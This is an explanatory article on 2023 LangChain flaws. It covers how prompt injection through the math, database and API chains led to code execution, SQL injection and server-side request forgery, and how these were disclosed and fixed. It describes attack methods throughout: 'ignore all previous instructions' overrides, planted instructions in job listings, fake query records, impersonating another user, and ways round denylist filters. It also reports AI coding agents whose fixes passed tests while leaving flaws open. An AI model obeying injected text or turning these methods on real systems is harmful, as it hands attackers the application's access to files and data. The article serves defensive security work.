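# Prompt injection leading to code execution, SQL injection and server-side request forgery in LangChain (2023)

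## Three LangChain components and how their flaws were disclosed

LangChain is an open-source library that Harrison Chase launched in October 2022. Programmers use it to build applications on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and to connect those models to tools such as databases, web services and calculators. In August 2023, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, described flaws in three LangChain components. Just by typing a question into an application built on one of these components, a person could make its server run Python code, execute database commands or fetch web addresses of their choosing.

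The names of all three attacks are older than language models. Remote code execution means running code of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine over a network. In SQL injection, text supplied by the attacker reaches a database as part of a command instead of as data (SQL is the language programs use to communicate with most databases). Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, means making a server send a request of the attacker's choice to a place the attacker may be unable to reach directly. The 2023 attacks were unusual because a language model wrote the dangerous input on the attacker's instructions.

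### Chains and prompt templates

A chain is a LangChain component that puts user input into a prompt, sends the prompt to a language model and acts on the reply. The prompt is all the text the model receives. The developer writes most of it beforehand, as a template with a slot for the user's input.

In LangChain's API chain, the model writes a web address and the server fetches it. The chain's prompt template, *API_URL_PROMPT_TEMPLATE*, begins with a web service's documentation, then tells the model to generate the full address that would answer the user's question and to leave out unnecessary data. This is followed by the label "Question:", a slot for the user's question, and the label "API url:". The user's input is therefore in the same text as the developer's instructions.

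The math chain (llm_math in LangChain's code) answers arithmetic questions by running Python that the model writes. Models of that period were bad at long calculations but could write a line of Python that did them. In a sample run from *LLM Math*, an early LangChain documentation page, the user asks for 13 raised to the power .3432. The model writes two lines of Python, and the chain runs them and returns about 2.4116.

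The same page has a sample template that opens "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". Willison (2022) credits the "You are GPT-3" prompt design to Riley Goodside. Goodside, posting as goodside (2022) on 10 September 2022, explained that the model produced the code and a person pasted it into Python, then pasted the result back. As the thread spread, Goodside added a warning to run the prompt only inside a security sandbox, an isolated environment where bad code can do little damage, because it "will gladly delete your hard drive if asked". The math chain automated the pasting. Its code also had a second source, as LangChain's *llm_math* describes the chain as "heavily borrowed" from a project on the programming site Replit. The danger of the technique was public knowledge more than four months before anyone reported it to LangChain as a flaw.

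The third component, the database chain (SQLDatabaseChain), has the model write an SQL query and runs it.

In *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, NVIDIA's Red Team described the same sequence in all three components. The user types a request, and the chain inserts it into the template and sends the result to the model. The chain turns the model's reply into a call to an interpreter, meaning any component that acts on text as a command, such as Python, a database engine or the HTTP client that fetches web pages. The chain then formats the interpreter's result, often by calling the model again, and returns it to the user. In *Practical LLM Security*, Harang (2024), a security architect at NVIDIA, summarized the sequence in two steps, in which the application tells the model to translate the request into something and then uses that something to get data.

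| Chain | What the model writes | Interpreter | What an attacker can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math chain | Python code | Python | Remote code execution |
| Database chain | An SQL query | The database engine | SQL injection |
| API chain | A web address | An HTTP client on the server | Server-side request forgery |

### Prompt injection and the trust boundary

Prompt injection uses input text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. NVIDIA explained it using an imaginary shoe shop's chatbot. The prompt template describes the model as Botty, a cheerful chatbot that discusses only shoes, never insults customers and admits when it does not know something. The template ends with a line introducing the customer's latest message, and the application appends whatever the customer typed.

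An ordinary customer asks for the best running shoe for a beginner. An attacker first types a line in capitals telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, then tells it to call the user a silly goose and explain that geese do not wear shoes, whatever the question. The attacker then copies the end of the shop's template by writing that the user has just said the following, and asks about running shoes. The model now receives two sets of instructions, both ending with the same lead-in to a customer's question, and nothing in the text shows which set the shop wrote. NVIDIA gave the attack an "excellent chance" of working but rated the harm as slight, because the attacker gets only an inane reply.

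Prompt injection does more harm when the model's reply goes to an interpreter. Against the math chain, the Red Team replaced the arithmetic question with an order to repeat a piece of code exactly. The model repeated it, and Python ran it. Similar wording worked on the other two chains. All three demonstrations used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and NVIDIA expected that other models would need slightly different phrasing. It published one successful run for each chain and no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they fail. The failure rate matters less on a public server, because an attacker can try again. Harang argues that because models pick each next piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, an improbable output will turn up given enough attempts.

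According to NVIDIA, the math chain rested on the naive assumption that the template would hold the model to code for solving math problems. Under that assumption, the user's text is suspect until the template wraps it, and the model's reply then counts as the application's own work and can go straight to Python. But an attacker's words can shape the reply, so it deserves no more trust than the question did. The trust boundary, the point past which a system treats input as safe, therefore belongs between the model's reply and the interpreter. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, a follow-up from late 2023, made this a rule for developers, who must put a trust boundary between a model's responses and whatever processes them.

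In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in a web page, document or other outside source, which the application later copies into the prompt while handling an innocent user's request.

### NVIDIA's argument

The reasoning behind the Red Team's recommendations comes down to four steps and a conclusion:

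1. The attacker supplies part of the prompt.
2. A prompt does not separate instructions from data.
3. The attacker can therefore control what the model writes.
4. The interpreter that acts on the model's writing has powers the attacker lacks.

Therefore the attacker can borrow those powers through the model, and developers should treat all model output as potentially malicious.

Step 1 is true of any chain that takes questions from strangers, and indirect injection extends it to chains that only read what strangers have written. The argument depends mostly on step 2. NVIDIA explained it in terms from network engineering, where good practice keeps the "control" plane (commands) separate from the "data" plane (the material that commands operate on). A prompt mixes the two in one text. In Harang's example, a developer's prompt asks for a translation into German, and the text to translate begins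 by telling the model to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. The model may answer 12, translate the whole sentence, or do both. Each is a defensible reading, because nothing in the prompt settles whether the sentence is an instruction or text to be translated.

Researchers have since tried to train models to distinguish authorized instructions from injected ones. *StruQ*, which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reviews, sends instructions and data to the model through separate channels and trains it to obey only the instruction channel. *Instruction Hierarchy* trains models to prioritize instructions from more privileged sources, and *SecAlign* trains them to prefer the authorized task to an injected one. These methods help but do not fully solve the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that instruction hierarchies reduce the risk without eliminating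 it, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*ASIDE* (2025) uses a test of how well models separate instructions from data. The test takes 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs and inserts an unrelated instruction, the probe, into either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the probe in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. A model that improves its score can still be vulnerable when connected to a Python interpreter, because an attacker needs only one probe to succeed.

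NVIDIA wrote in 2023 that prompt injection "cannot be effectively mitigated" and that attackers could reliably control a model's output. That was a fair description of text-davinci-003, but it now looks too strong for models trained to resist. The conclusion still holds because it depends only on attacker control being impossible to rule out, which remains the case on the evidence up to late 2026.

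LangChain (2023) pointed out that a model may also produce unsafe output without any attacker, simply because it "messes up", and gave the examples of a web request that deletes data and code that deletes every file. A developer who thought step 3 was false would therefore still want a check between the model and the interpreter.

Step 4 determines whether the trick is harmless or a breach. Someone who runs the math chain on their own laptop gains nothing by tricking it into running Python, because they could have run the code anyway. On a company's server, the same trick gives them whatever access the server has. The damage therefore depends on what the interpreter is allowed to do, which developers can decide, whereas they mostly can't control how easily the model is tricked.

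### What NVIDIA advised

Most of the advice therefore concerns the code that interprets the model's output. Developers should inspect and clean that output before extracting anything from it. They should also strictly parameterize every call to an outside service, which means the developer fixes the form of the call in advance, the model fills in only particular values, and the program checks those values for type and content. NVIDIA later gave the example of an email tool that might accept a message's ID and a named operation such as "reply" or "forward", and might forward mail only to people already in the user's address book.

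Each call should also run with least privilege, which means having only the permissions its task needs. NVIDIA added that the call should have the lowest level of privilege held by anyone who contributed to the prompt, a rule that ordinary software rarely requires. If an administrator asks a question and the application adds a stranger's web page to the prompt for context, the resulting database query should run with the stranger's rights, since the stranger may in effect have written it. An application that reads the open web while serving privileged users would lose much of its usefulness by following this rule. NVIDIA went further and recommended that developers avoid connecting models to such resources at all whenever they reasonably can.

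Some of NVIDIA's recommendations are stronger than others. The company also told developers to check user input for injection attempts, but instructions in plain English have no fixed form to search for. Strict parameters suit web requests, which have a destination and a few values that a program can check, better than the math chain, which must evaluate expressions that aren't known in advance.

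### From the first report to publication

NVIDIA acknowledged that it was not the first to find the code-execution flaw. A third party reported it publicly on 30 January 2023 in an issue on GitHub, where LangChain's developers keep their code. Two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. At the end of March, NVIDIA requested a CVE (a public identifier for a software vulnerability), citing the flaw's severity and the lack of an immediate fix from LangChain.

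MITRE published the registry entry, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), on 5 April. It cites two GitHub issues (814 and 1026), a proposed code change (1119) and a tweet by Harang. The three GitHub items are probably the three reports that NVIDIA gave dates for. The user zachschillaci27 wrote the proposed change, an early attempt at a patch. The security firm Include Security later examined it in Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* and found it inadequate.

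NVIDIA reported the other two flaws to LangChain on 20 April and waited fifteen weeks to describe them publicly. MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) disclosed one of them, the SQL flaw, earlier, on 6 July. Harang acknowledged that a GitHub user, @asimjalis, had also reported that flaw. On 31 July LangChain announced that it had moved every component with a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental. It thanked Harang and the NVIDIA team, along with Justin Flick, Or Raz and Boaz Wasserman.

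NVIDIA's post followed on 3 August, according to Adversa AI's *LLM Security and Prompt Engineering Digest*. LangChain's developers had approved publication. NVIDIA said it published then because the flaws were potentially severe, prompt injection was by then widely understood, and LangChain had removed the chains from its latest version. The official record for the API chain flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023), appeared only on 20 October. The number NVIDIA had given for the SQL flaw duplicated the July record, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), an entry in the catalog of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, now contains little more than a notice not to use that number.

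Another reason NVIDIA thought publication was safe was that the flaws lay in chains that LangChain seemed to provide "largely as examples", not in the core engine that developers use to build their own chains. This limits the number of exposed applications to those that used the three chains, but people copy examples, so other applications may have similar flaws. Harang's 2024 list of problems that NVIDIA had met in practice includes the same three kinds of attack, each through a tool connected to a model. In these attacks, a system takes in untrusted input, processes it with something an adversary can manipulate, and passes the result to a tool that acts on it. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) calls this sequence the "universal antipattern". It applies the idea to software agents that browse the web and edit code, and advises developers to design their systems as if prompt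 injection will succeed.

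## Code execution through the math chain

Prompt injection in NVIDIA's shoe-shop example produced only a silly reply, but in the math chain it led to remote code execution. The attacker's code had the same access to files, passwords and other computers as the application.

### From a question to running code

The original math chain passed the model's reply to exec, a built-in Python function that runs text as a program. NVIDIA's example of a proper question was "What is the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers?" The model might reply with a short program that calculated the six numbers, added them and printed the total. The chain ran the program and gave the user the printed answer, 20.

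The code in the Red Team's demonstration only displayed the contents of a file, but NVIDIA noted that nearly any Python code would have worked because the chain gave the model's code access to the full interpreter.

The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to MITRE's record, the attack is simple, works over a network, and needs neither an account nor any action by another user. The possible harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated "high". The score is for a math chain open to anyone, so the risk would be lower for a company that offered one only to its own staff. In February 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to the record that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total, but it listed no known exploitation.

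### One expression in place of a program

Commenters on the early reports wanted LangChain to run the model's code in a sandbox. According to a later GitHub issue, "environmental issues" prevented this, which probably means that no single sandbox worked on all the systems where people ran LangChain. The developers instead adopted pull request 2943, a proposed code change that replaced exec with numexpr.evaluate. numexpr is a Python library for fast arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

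NumExpr's user guide describes a small language with arithmetic, comparisons, operations on individual bits and a few dozen functions such as sine, logarithm and square root. It has no loops or imports and no way to open a file. For the Fibonacci question, the model now writes 1+1+2+3+5+8, numexpr adds the numbers, and the user again sees 20.

The answer is the same, but Python used to generate the sequence, and now the model must supply the six numbers and numexpr only adds them. That is easy for six numbers, but for the first sixty the model would have to write out all sixty, the last of them thirteen digits long, or use a formula for the total. LangChain had built the chain because models were bad at that kind of calculation.

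The same remedy was hard to apply elsewhere in LangChain. According to the GitHub issue, two other tools still used exec, and agents for analyzing tables of data depended on them. Its author doubted that a narrower language would help there, because even a model restricted to Pandas, a popular data-analysis library, could read and write files.

MITRE lists LangChain "through 0.0.131" as affected, while NVIDIA says version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit. MITRE published its record on 5 April 2023, before the fix, so its figure was probably the latest version that anyone had checked. Release notes collected in Safety's *Langchain* support NVIDIA's figure. The fix, pull request 2943, is missing from every release between 0.0.135 and 0.0.140, and GitHub numbers pull requests in order, so earlier releases could not have contained it. Versions 0.0.132 to 0.0.140 were therefore almost certainly vulnerable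 too, but a scanner that relied on MITRE's range would have passed them as safe.

### The eval inside numexpr

The new design was safe only if numexpr accepted nothing but arithmetic. On 7 July 2023, GitHub user corgeman (2023) reported in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input* that numexpr's evaluate function passed its input to eval, another built-in Python function. The report included a string that made numexpr run an operating-system command.

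Python's eval can be dangerous even though it evaluates only a single expression, while exec runs a whole program. An expression can call functions, including ones that start other programs. Batchelder (2012) explained this in *Eval really is dangerous*, using one string that evaluates to 17 and another that would delete every file on the computer. When LangChain stopped passing the model's text to exec and used numexpr instead, it unintentionally passed the text to eval, so numexpr accepted much more than its user guide described.

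NVIDIA published its findings four weeks after corgeman's report and said only that LangChain had patched "this particular exploit". A new identifier followed on 1 September, when OSV's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) described code execution in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr. The security company Miggo traced the problem to the math chain. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists the flaw under numexpr instead, with the same 9.8 score as the original.

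Numexpr seems to deserve some of the blame, although one participant in the numexpr discussion blamed LangChain alone, arguing that any application that exposes eval to strangers is vulnerable. As far as corgeman knew, numexpr's documentation did not mention eval, and two other people in the discussion, one of them a numexpr user, were surprised to learn that the library used it. LangChain's mistake was to rely on numexpr for security without checking how it worked. Robert McLeod, then numexpr's maintainer, explained in the same discussion that the library dated from the late 2000s and existed to speed up large calculations. McLeod added that it was never meant to handle user input, and that repeated attempts to discourage that use had failed.

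numexpr 2.8.5 kept eval and put a filter in front of it. NumExpr's *Release Notes* list what the filter forbids: double underscores, colons, semicolons and access to an object's attributes, except for the real and imaginary parts of a number. Each ban closes a known route out of arithmetic. Double underscores, for example, mark the names of Python's internal machinery, and a colon can introduce a small function inside an expression.

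A user soon pointed out that Python converts some unusual characters into ordinary letters, so the filter missed attribute names written in those characters. The user suggested listing the two permitted attributes instead. McLeod tried to write such an allowlist but found it much harder to express as a text pattern. The filter also rejected valid expressions. It blocked pandas' own calls to numexpr because they contained double underscores, and a scientist's X-ray analysis software failed because the filter refused a number in scientific notation.

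McLeod (2023) announced version 2.8.6 in *ANN* on 12 September, with a better filter and a setting to turn it off. The next two versions fixed more false alarms. McLeod thought the proper fix was a real parser, a program that works out the structure of an expression and accepts only the parts it has rules for. An unfinished version 3 of NumExpr had one, but McLeod had no time to transfer it. NumExpr's notes up to version 2.13 don't mention such a transfer.

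LangChain responded in version 0.0.308 by making numexpr an optional dependency. This helped applications that had installed numexpr without needing it. Applications that used the math chain still needed numexpr, and their safety depended on having numexpr 2.8.5 or later.

LangChain has since deprecated the math chain, so it still works but developers should stop using it. The deprecation dates from version 0.2.13, and LangChain plans to remove the chain in 2.0.0, according to its *LLMMathChain*. The sample replacement is a calculator tool that the model can call. It still passes the model's expression to numexpr.evaluate, with an empty set of global variables to "restrict access to globals". Batchelder lists that precaution among the common ones that fail to make eval safe, so numexpr's filter is still the main protection against the model's text running as Python code.

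### Two more chains that did math

LangChain repeated the mistake in October 2023, when it added LLMSymbolicMathChain to its experimental package. This chain does algebra with SymPy, a Python library that manipulates expressions such as x² + 2x without needing a value for x. Safety's *PyPI* (2024) attributes the resulting flaw, CVE-2024-46946, to the chain passing untrusted input to SymPy's `sympify` function, which uses `eval`.

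After the fix, the chain will not start until developers state whether to allow "dangerous requests". If they allow them, the chain uses sympify as before. If they don't, it uses SymPy's parse_expr with 33 supplied names, such as sin, sqrt and pi. LangChain's documentation describes this second mode as allowing only predefined operations, and tells developers never to use the sympify mode in production. Requiring this choice is better than leaving the danger hidden. But the chain does not check the expression before parsing it, and parse_expr also calls eval internally, so the safer mode still depends on how well SymPy restricts eval.

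PALChain, named after the technique of program-aided language models, turns a word problem into a Python program and runs it. OSV's *GHSA-57fc-8q82-gfp3* (2023) recorded code execution through exec in this chain in July 2023, also with a score of 9.8. LangChain could not switch PALChain to single expressions because its purpose was to run programs. The proposed fix was to forbid imports, block exec and eval, and limit running time, according to *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), a developer's blog post from that month. The developer welcomed this as an extra layer of defense but warned that it would not fully fix the vulnerability.

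Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, soon showed that an attacker could bypass PALChain's check. The check converted the program into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements and function calls, then looked for import statements and calls to four functions: system, exec, execfile and eval. It did not look for a function that Python also provides for importing modules. An attacker could call that function to load a module that runs system commands.

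The researchers reported their findings to LangChain on 1 September 2023, and the developers put a warning on the package's download page the next day. The fix for this flaw, CVE-2023-44467, extended the list of forbidden functions. In February 2024 another record, CVE-2024-27444, described a way around the extended list using internal Python attributes the list had missed.

### A narrower language, a denylist or a sandbox

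PALChain's list and numexpr's filter are both denylists, and both failed because Python has many routes to the same dangerous function and an attacker needs only one that the list omits. Attackers got past PALChain's check twice, even though it was the more sophisticated of the two and examined the code's structure instead of its characters. A denylist can stop careless attacks, but these failures give little reason to make one the main defense.

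A narrower language with no dangerous commands removes the need to search for them, provided that its interpreter accepts nothing else. numexpr did not meet that condition. asteval, a Python library that evaluates expressions by working through their syntax tree instead of calling eval, comes closer. It blocks the known attacks on eval. In early tests it ran at roughly a quarter of Python's speed, which hardly matters for a single arithmetic question. Its documentation does not guarantee complete safety, because a user who can crash Python may be able to do further harm.

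A library's stated purpose is not enough evidence that it is safe either. expr-eval is a JavaScript library for evaluating mathematical expressions safely, yet OSV's *GHSA-jc85-fpwf-qm7x* (2025) reports that an attacker could run arbitrary code through the variables passed in with an expression. The attack apparently would not have worked on a calculator in which the developer fixed the variables and the model wrote only the expression.

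The 2023 blog post describes a sandbox for PyPy, an alternative version of Python. A trusted program starts a second Python process that cannot read files or use the network directly. To do either, the second process must send a request to the trusted program, which can refuse it. The sandbox also limits the second process's memory and processor time. According to the post, this approach works less well with the standard version of Python, and sandboxes are hard to get right and can be brittle.

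A sandbox lets the model keep writing whole programs, so it is the only one of the three remedies that suits PALChain or the data-analysis agents. But it protects only what is outside it. If an agent analyzes customer records, those records have to be inside the sandbox, where an attacker's code can also read them.

For the math chain, a narrow language with its own parser looks like the best of the three options. Arithmetic needs no files, network or imports, so there is little reason to give the model access to them and then build a sandbox to restrict it. The narrow language lacks loops, so an application that needs them should use a sandbox instead.

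### How common the fault is

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses the math chain's CVE-2023-29374 as an example of a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with the help of a language model. The team tried to count the publicly recorded flaws of this kind. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers judged each candidate by hand. Only 41 (1.4%) qualified, and most of the rest were ordinary software bugs in AI projects. The collection of classified flaws is called LiLCVE.

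Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 20 worked like the math chain's flaw, through code or expressions that the model wrote. The 41 were also unusually severe, with 51.2% rated critical, though severity ratings don't measure how often attacks happen, only how bad they could be. The count leaves out flaws in private applications, which rarely receive CVE numbers.

NVIDIA's experience fills part of that gap, because its Red Team tests AI systems before release. In 2025, after assessing dozens of applications, NVIDIA published advice that named running exec or eval on model output as one of the most serious and recurring problems. It found that developers often introduce these functions to draw charts, and that some then extend them to calculations, database queries and data analysis. Filters around the model were not a reliable defense. The team demonstrated an injection that wrapped its command in several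 layers of text, each of which got it past a different obstacle on the way to exec. NVIDIA recommends that applications determine which operation the model's output calls for and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. It recommends an isolated sandbox for applications that must run new code.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws. They paired five agents with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and counted a repair as successful if it stopped a set of attacks without breaking the software's normal functions. On average the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws, against 36.6% of the other flaws in LiLCVE. The best result was 22 out of 41, from the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex. Adding up the results of all the pairings gives large differences between types of flaw:

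| What happened to the model's output | Flaws | Successful repairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software ran it as code or an expression | 20 | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| The software ran it as a database query | 7 | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| It selected or controlled a tool | 7 | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| The software displayed it as active web content | 4 | 5 of 64 | 8% |
| The software parsed it or used it to choose the next step | 3 | 33 of 60 | 55% |

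Most of these groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the agents did better with generated code than with database queries or tools. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a call to exec or eval is an obvious place to make the repair. Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of failed attempts left the software working but still open to attack, and another 11% to 25% stopped the attacks but broke a normal function.

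Even the successes may be less secure than they look. The researchers wrote several variants of each attack but kept only those that the developers' official fix blocked, so no test used an attack that defeated that fix. An agent that repaired the math chain as LangChain did, by replacing exec with an old version of numexpr, could pass every test while the model's text still went to eval.

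## SQL injection through the database chain

A calculator needs very little of Python, so LangChain could try to restrict the math chain to a smaller language. It mostly can't do the same for the database chain, whose purpose is to write SQL. Companies use that chain so that people can ask questions no programmer anticipated, and each question needs a new query.

### Fixed statements and model-written ones

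Classical SQL injection affects applications that build queries by joining pieces of text. Suppose a shop lets customer 17 search past orders, and its program pastes whatever the customer types between the quotation marks in this statement:

`SELECT item, total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17 AND item = '...'`

If the customer types "boots", the database returns that customer's boot orders. But a quotation mark in the input ends the quoted text early, and the database engine treats the rest of the input as SQL. The customer can then add a condition that is true for every row and get the whole table.

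The standard fix is a parameterized query. The programmer writes the statement with placeholders for the values, and the program sends the values separately. The database engine determines the statement's structure only from the fixed text, so it treats a quotation mark in a value as an ordinary character. The customer's input can change which rows match but not what the statement does.

In the database chain, the model writes the whole SQL statement, including the command, table names, conditions and values. Sending the values separately would give little protection, because an attacker could still influence the rest of the statement. Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL* (2026) makes this point about all systems that turn questions into SQL, and adds that the conversation history and any retrieved data can also influence the query.

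Parameters become useful again if the model doesn't write the whole SQL statement. In Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, the model fills in a form with a table, columns, a filter, a sort order and a number of rows. Ordinary code then builds the statement and passes the filter's value as a parameter. Users can make only the queries the form allows, but the developer still has to decide whose rows each user may see, because the form allows a request for customer 18's orders no matter who is asking.

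### NVIDIA's demonstration

The Red Team attacked a chain connected to PostgreSQL, an open-source database system. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* that the chain's template lists the database's tables and sets out a form with the labels Question, SQLQuery, SQLResult and Answer. The model writes the query, and the chain stops the model before it can invent a result. The chain then runs the query, adds the real result to the form and calls the model again for the answer.

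Instead of a question, NVIDIA's team entered an order to ignore all previous instructions. The model then wrote the SQL the team wanted, and the chain ran it. According to Miggo, the demonstration harmlessly checked PostgreSQL's settings, but the chain would have run a destructive command in the same way. NVIDIA found that the attack still worked in LangChain 0.0.193.

Pedro and colleagues needed even less effort with LangChain 0.0.189 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they typed a command to delete the users table, the chain ran it. When they asked in plain English to change someone's phone number, the model wrote the update. They had no instruction to override, because LangChain's default template did not forbid changing the data.

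### Whether this is a vulnerability

LangChain built the chain to run SQL that a model writes, so one could argue that it was working as designed. In a warning later added to the code, *Add security warning to experimental SQLDatabaseChain class*, LangChain said that the most reliable way to stop a chain from running an unwanted command is to deny it permission to run that command. The database then enforces the rule, which LangChain considered easier to set up properly than any check it could add itself. For related chains that run Python, LangChain described the necessary isolation as "the responsibility of the user of this code", meaning the developer.

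NVIDIA and MITRE took the opposing view and treated the behavior as a flaw in the chain, because it lets users act with database permissions that the operator did not mean to give them. For example, a customer typing into a shop's chat window can use the shop's own permissions.

LangChain is right that a general library cannot know which orders belong to customer 17, or whether a chatbot should be able to cancel one, so only the developer can write those rules. But LangChain chose the defaults, and it added the warning only after the flaw became public. The short sample program in Pedro and colleagues' paper shows how easily a developer could go wrong. It connects the chatbot to PostgreSQL as "postgres", the usual name of the administrator account.

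As with the math chain, the danger depends on what users could already do. The chain is only a convenience for an analyst who already has the chain's permissions, but it gives a customer access that the shop never granted. The fault lies partly in how the developer set up the application and partly in the component, which made the unsafe setup easier than a safe one.

### Customer 17 and the orders table

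Suppose the shop replaces its search box with a chatbot built on the database chain. Customer 17 has logged in, and the orders table holds every customer's orders.

The developer's easiest precaution is to tell the model in the prompt only to read from the database. This prevents some accidents, such as a deletion when the customer writes "get rid of my last order", and stops crude attacks. But an attacker may still override this instruction with prompt injection.

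A read-only database account is a much stronger defense. If the model writes a deletion, PostgreSQL rejects it, whatever the customer typed. The account doesn't protect privacy, though, because it can still read customer 18's orders, or every order in the table.

The developer can also grant access to only some columns. That could hide all delivery addresses from the chatbot, but customer 17 would still see what everyone else had bought. To prevent that, the database has to restrict access by row. Atlas (2026) gives an example of a row-level security policy on an orders table that limits an account to the rows of one tenant (one of several customers sharing a system). With a similar policy for customer 17, even a query for the entire table returns only that customer's orders.

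A restricted view has the same effect. A view is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table, and the developer can define one that contains only customer 17's orders. The chatbot's account must then have access to the view but not to the underlying table.

Both methods depend on how the application identifies the customer to the database. The application must take the customer's number from the login, because the customer can type any number into the chat. It must also keep the number where the model's SQL can't alter it. If a policy relies on a session setting that ordinary queries can change, an attacker can have the model change that setting. PostgreSQL exempts administrators, and usually a table's owner, from row-level policies, so a policy would not have restricted a chatbot connected as "postgres".

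A query with restricted access can still run too long. Microsoft warns that a valid query can scan too much data and slow a database for everyone who shares it. The shop therefore needs to limit running time as well as access.

### Seven attacks and four defenses

Pedro and colleagues posted their study in August 2023 and later published it as *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. They built a small job-listing site with a chatbot whose database account had full permissions, leaving the model as the only safeguard. They ran seven attacks 30 times each with GPT-3.5. Where possible, they tested each attack on both the database chain, which runs one query per question, and LangChain's SQL agent, which can run several.

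Three of the attacks used the default template, and all three succeeded every time. The researchers then added rules to the prompt telling the model never to modify data and to write "REFUSE" if someone asked it to. A plain order to ignore the previous instructions and delete the users table now failed. However, when the attacker used the template's format to write a fake record of a successful deletion and then repeated the request, the model continued the pattern, and the attack succeeded in all 30 runs.

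The next rule told the model to return only the current user's data, and the prompt gave it that user's number. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query requiring the user number to be both 1 and 2, which matched nothing. But user 1 could get the address by claiming to be user 2. The same trick would work for customer 17 if the shop relied on its prompt to keep customers' data private.

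The last two attacks were indirect. An attacker posted a job whose description contained instructions, and a different user later asked the chatbot about job descriptions. In one attack, the planted text made the chatbot reply that there were no jobs. This worked every time on the chain and 60% of the time on the agent. In the other, the text made the agent replace a victim's email address and then answer the original question normally. This worked in all 30 runs. The chain was safe from the second attack only because it could not run a second query.

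Row-level permissions would not stop the false answer about jobs, because the innocent user was allowed to read the listing and the harm came from what the model did with it.

To see whether the results depended on GPT-3.5, the team also tested GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent. Both attacks on prompt rules and the false-answer attack worked on the other four. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, and the email attack failed against it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck repeating the update. The researchers gave no success rates for these six models and rewrote most of the prompts to suit them. All seven models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work today.

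The team tested four defenses on a bookshop application with about 212,000 books and two million reviews:

| Defense | Attacks it stopped | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | Deleting tables, changing records, replacing the email address | Negligible |
| Rewriting the model's query so that it covers only the user's own rows | Dumping a table, reading another user's data | 1.87 milliseconds |
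| Putting the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Dumping a table, reading another user's data | 0.7 milliseconds |
| A second model that checks query results for planted instructions | The false answer, replacing the email address | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds |

Together the four defenses stopped all seven attacks, but the researchers reran only the original attacks and did not design new ones to get around the defenses. This limitation matters most for the second model, which the researchers acknowledge an attacker can also try to manipulate. The second model was also the slowest defense, adding 8% to 20% to the time taken to answer a question. Loading data into the prompt is fast, but large amounts raise the cost of every call to the model.

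The rewriting defense replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a subquery that selects only the permitted rows, much as a restricted view would. Pedro and colleagues wrote their own program for this partly because they mistakenly believed that database permissions apply only to whole tables. PostgreSQL 14, which their job site used, also supports column permissions and row-level policies. Using those is safer than rewriting queries in Python, because a rewriter has to recognize every way that SQL can refer to a table, which the database engine already does.

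### Filtering words or controlling actions

The same choice between inspecting a query's text and controlling what the database engine does came up in LlamaIndex, another open-source library for connecting language models to data. One of its components used a model to answer questions by writing SQL for SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside an application. OSV's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) describes how prompt injection let an attacker create files on the server or make the service unavailable, and rates the flaw's severity at 7.1.

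The dangerous command was ATTACH DATABASE, which opens a second database file and creates the file if it doesn't exist. When Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents repair the flaw, one agent's fix searched the model's SQL for forbidden words. This blocked the attack but also rejected harmless queries that used a name such as "attach".

LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authorizer instead. SQLite calls this function while preparing a statement, once for each action the statement would take, to allow or deny that action. A column named "attach" causes no trouble, because reading a column is a different action from attaching a file. SQLite has no user accounts, so an authorizer partly replaces the account permissions available in PostgreSQL. It can't distinguish between rows, however, so if the shop used SQLite, it would still need a restricted view for customer 17.

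### The move to langchain_experimental

LangChain dealt with the database chain by moving it to an experimental package. On 21 July 2023, in *remove CVEs (#8092)*, Chase (2023) copied it there along with two other components that had public vulnerability records: PALChain and a function for loading prompts from Python files. Chase described the change as "Zero changes to functionality" and gave developers a week before the originals disappeared from the main package. In its migration guide, LangChain told developers to install the new package, langchain_experimental, and change one line of code to import the database chain from there.

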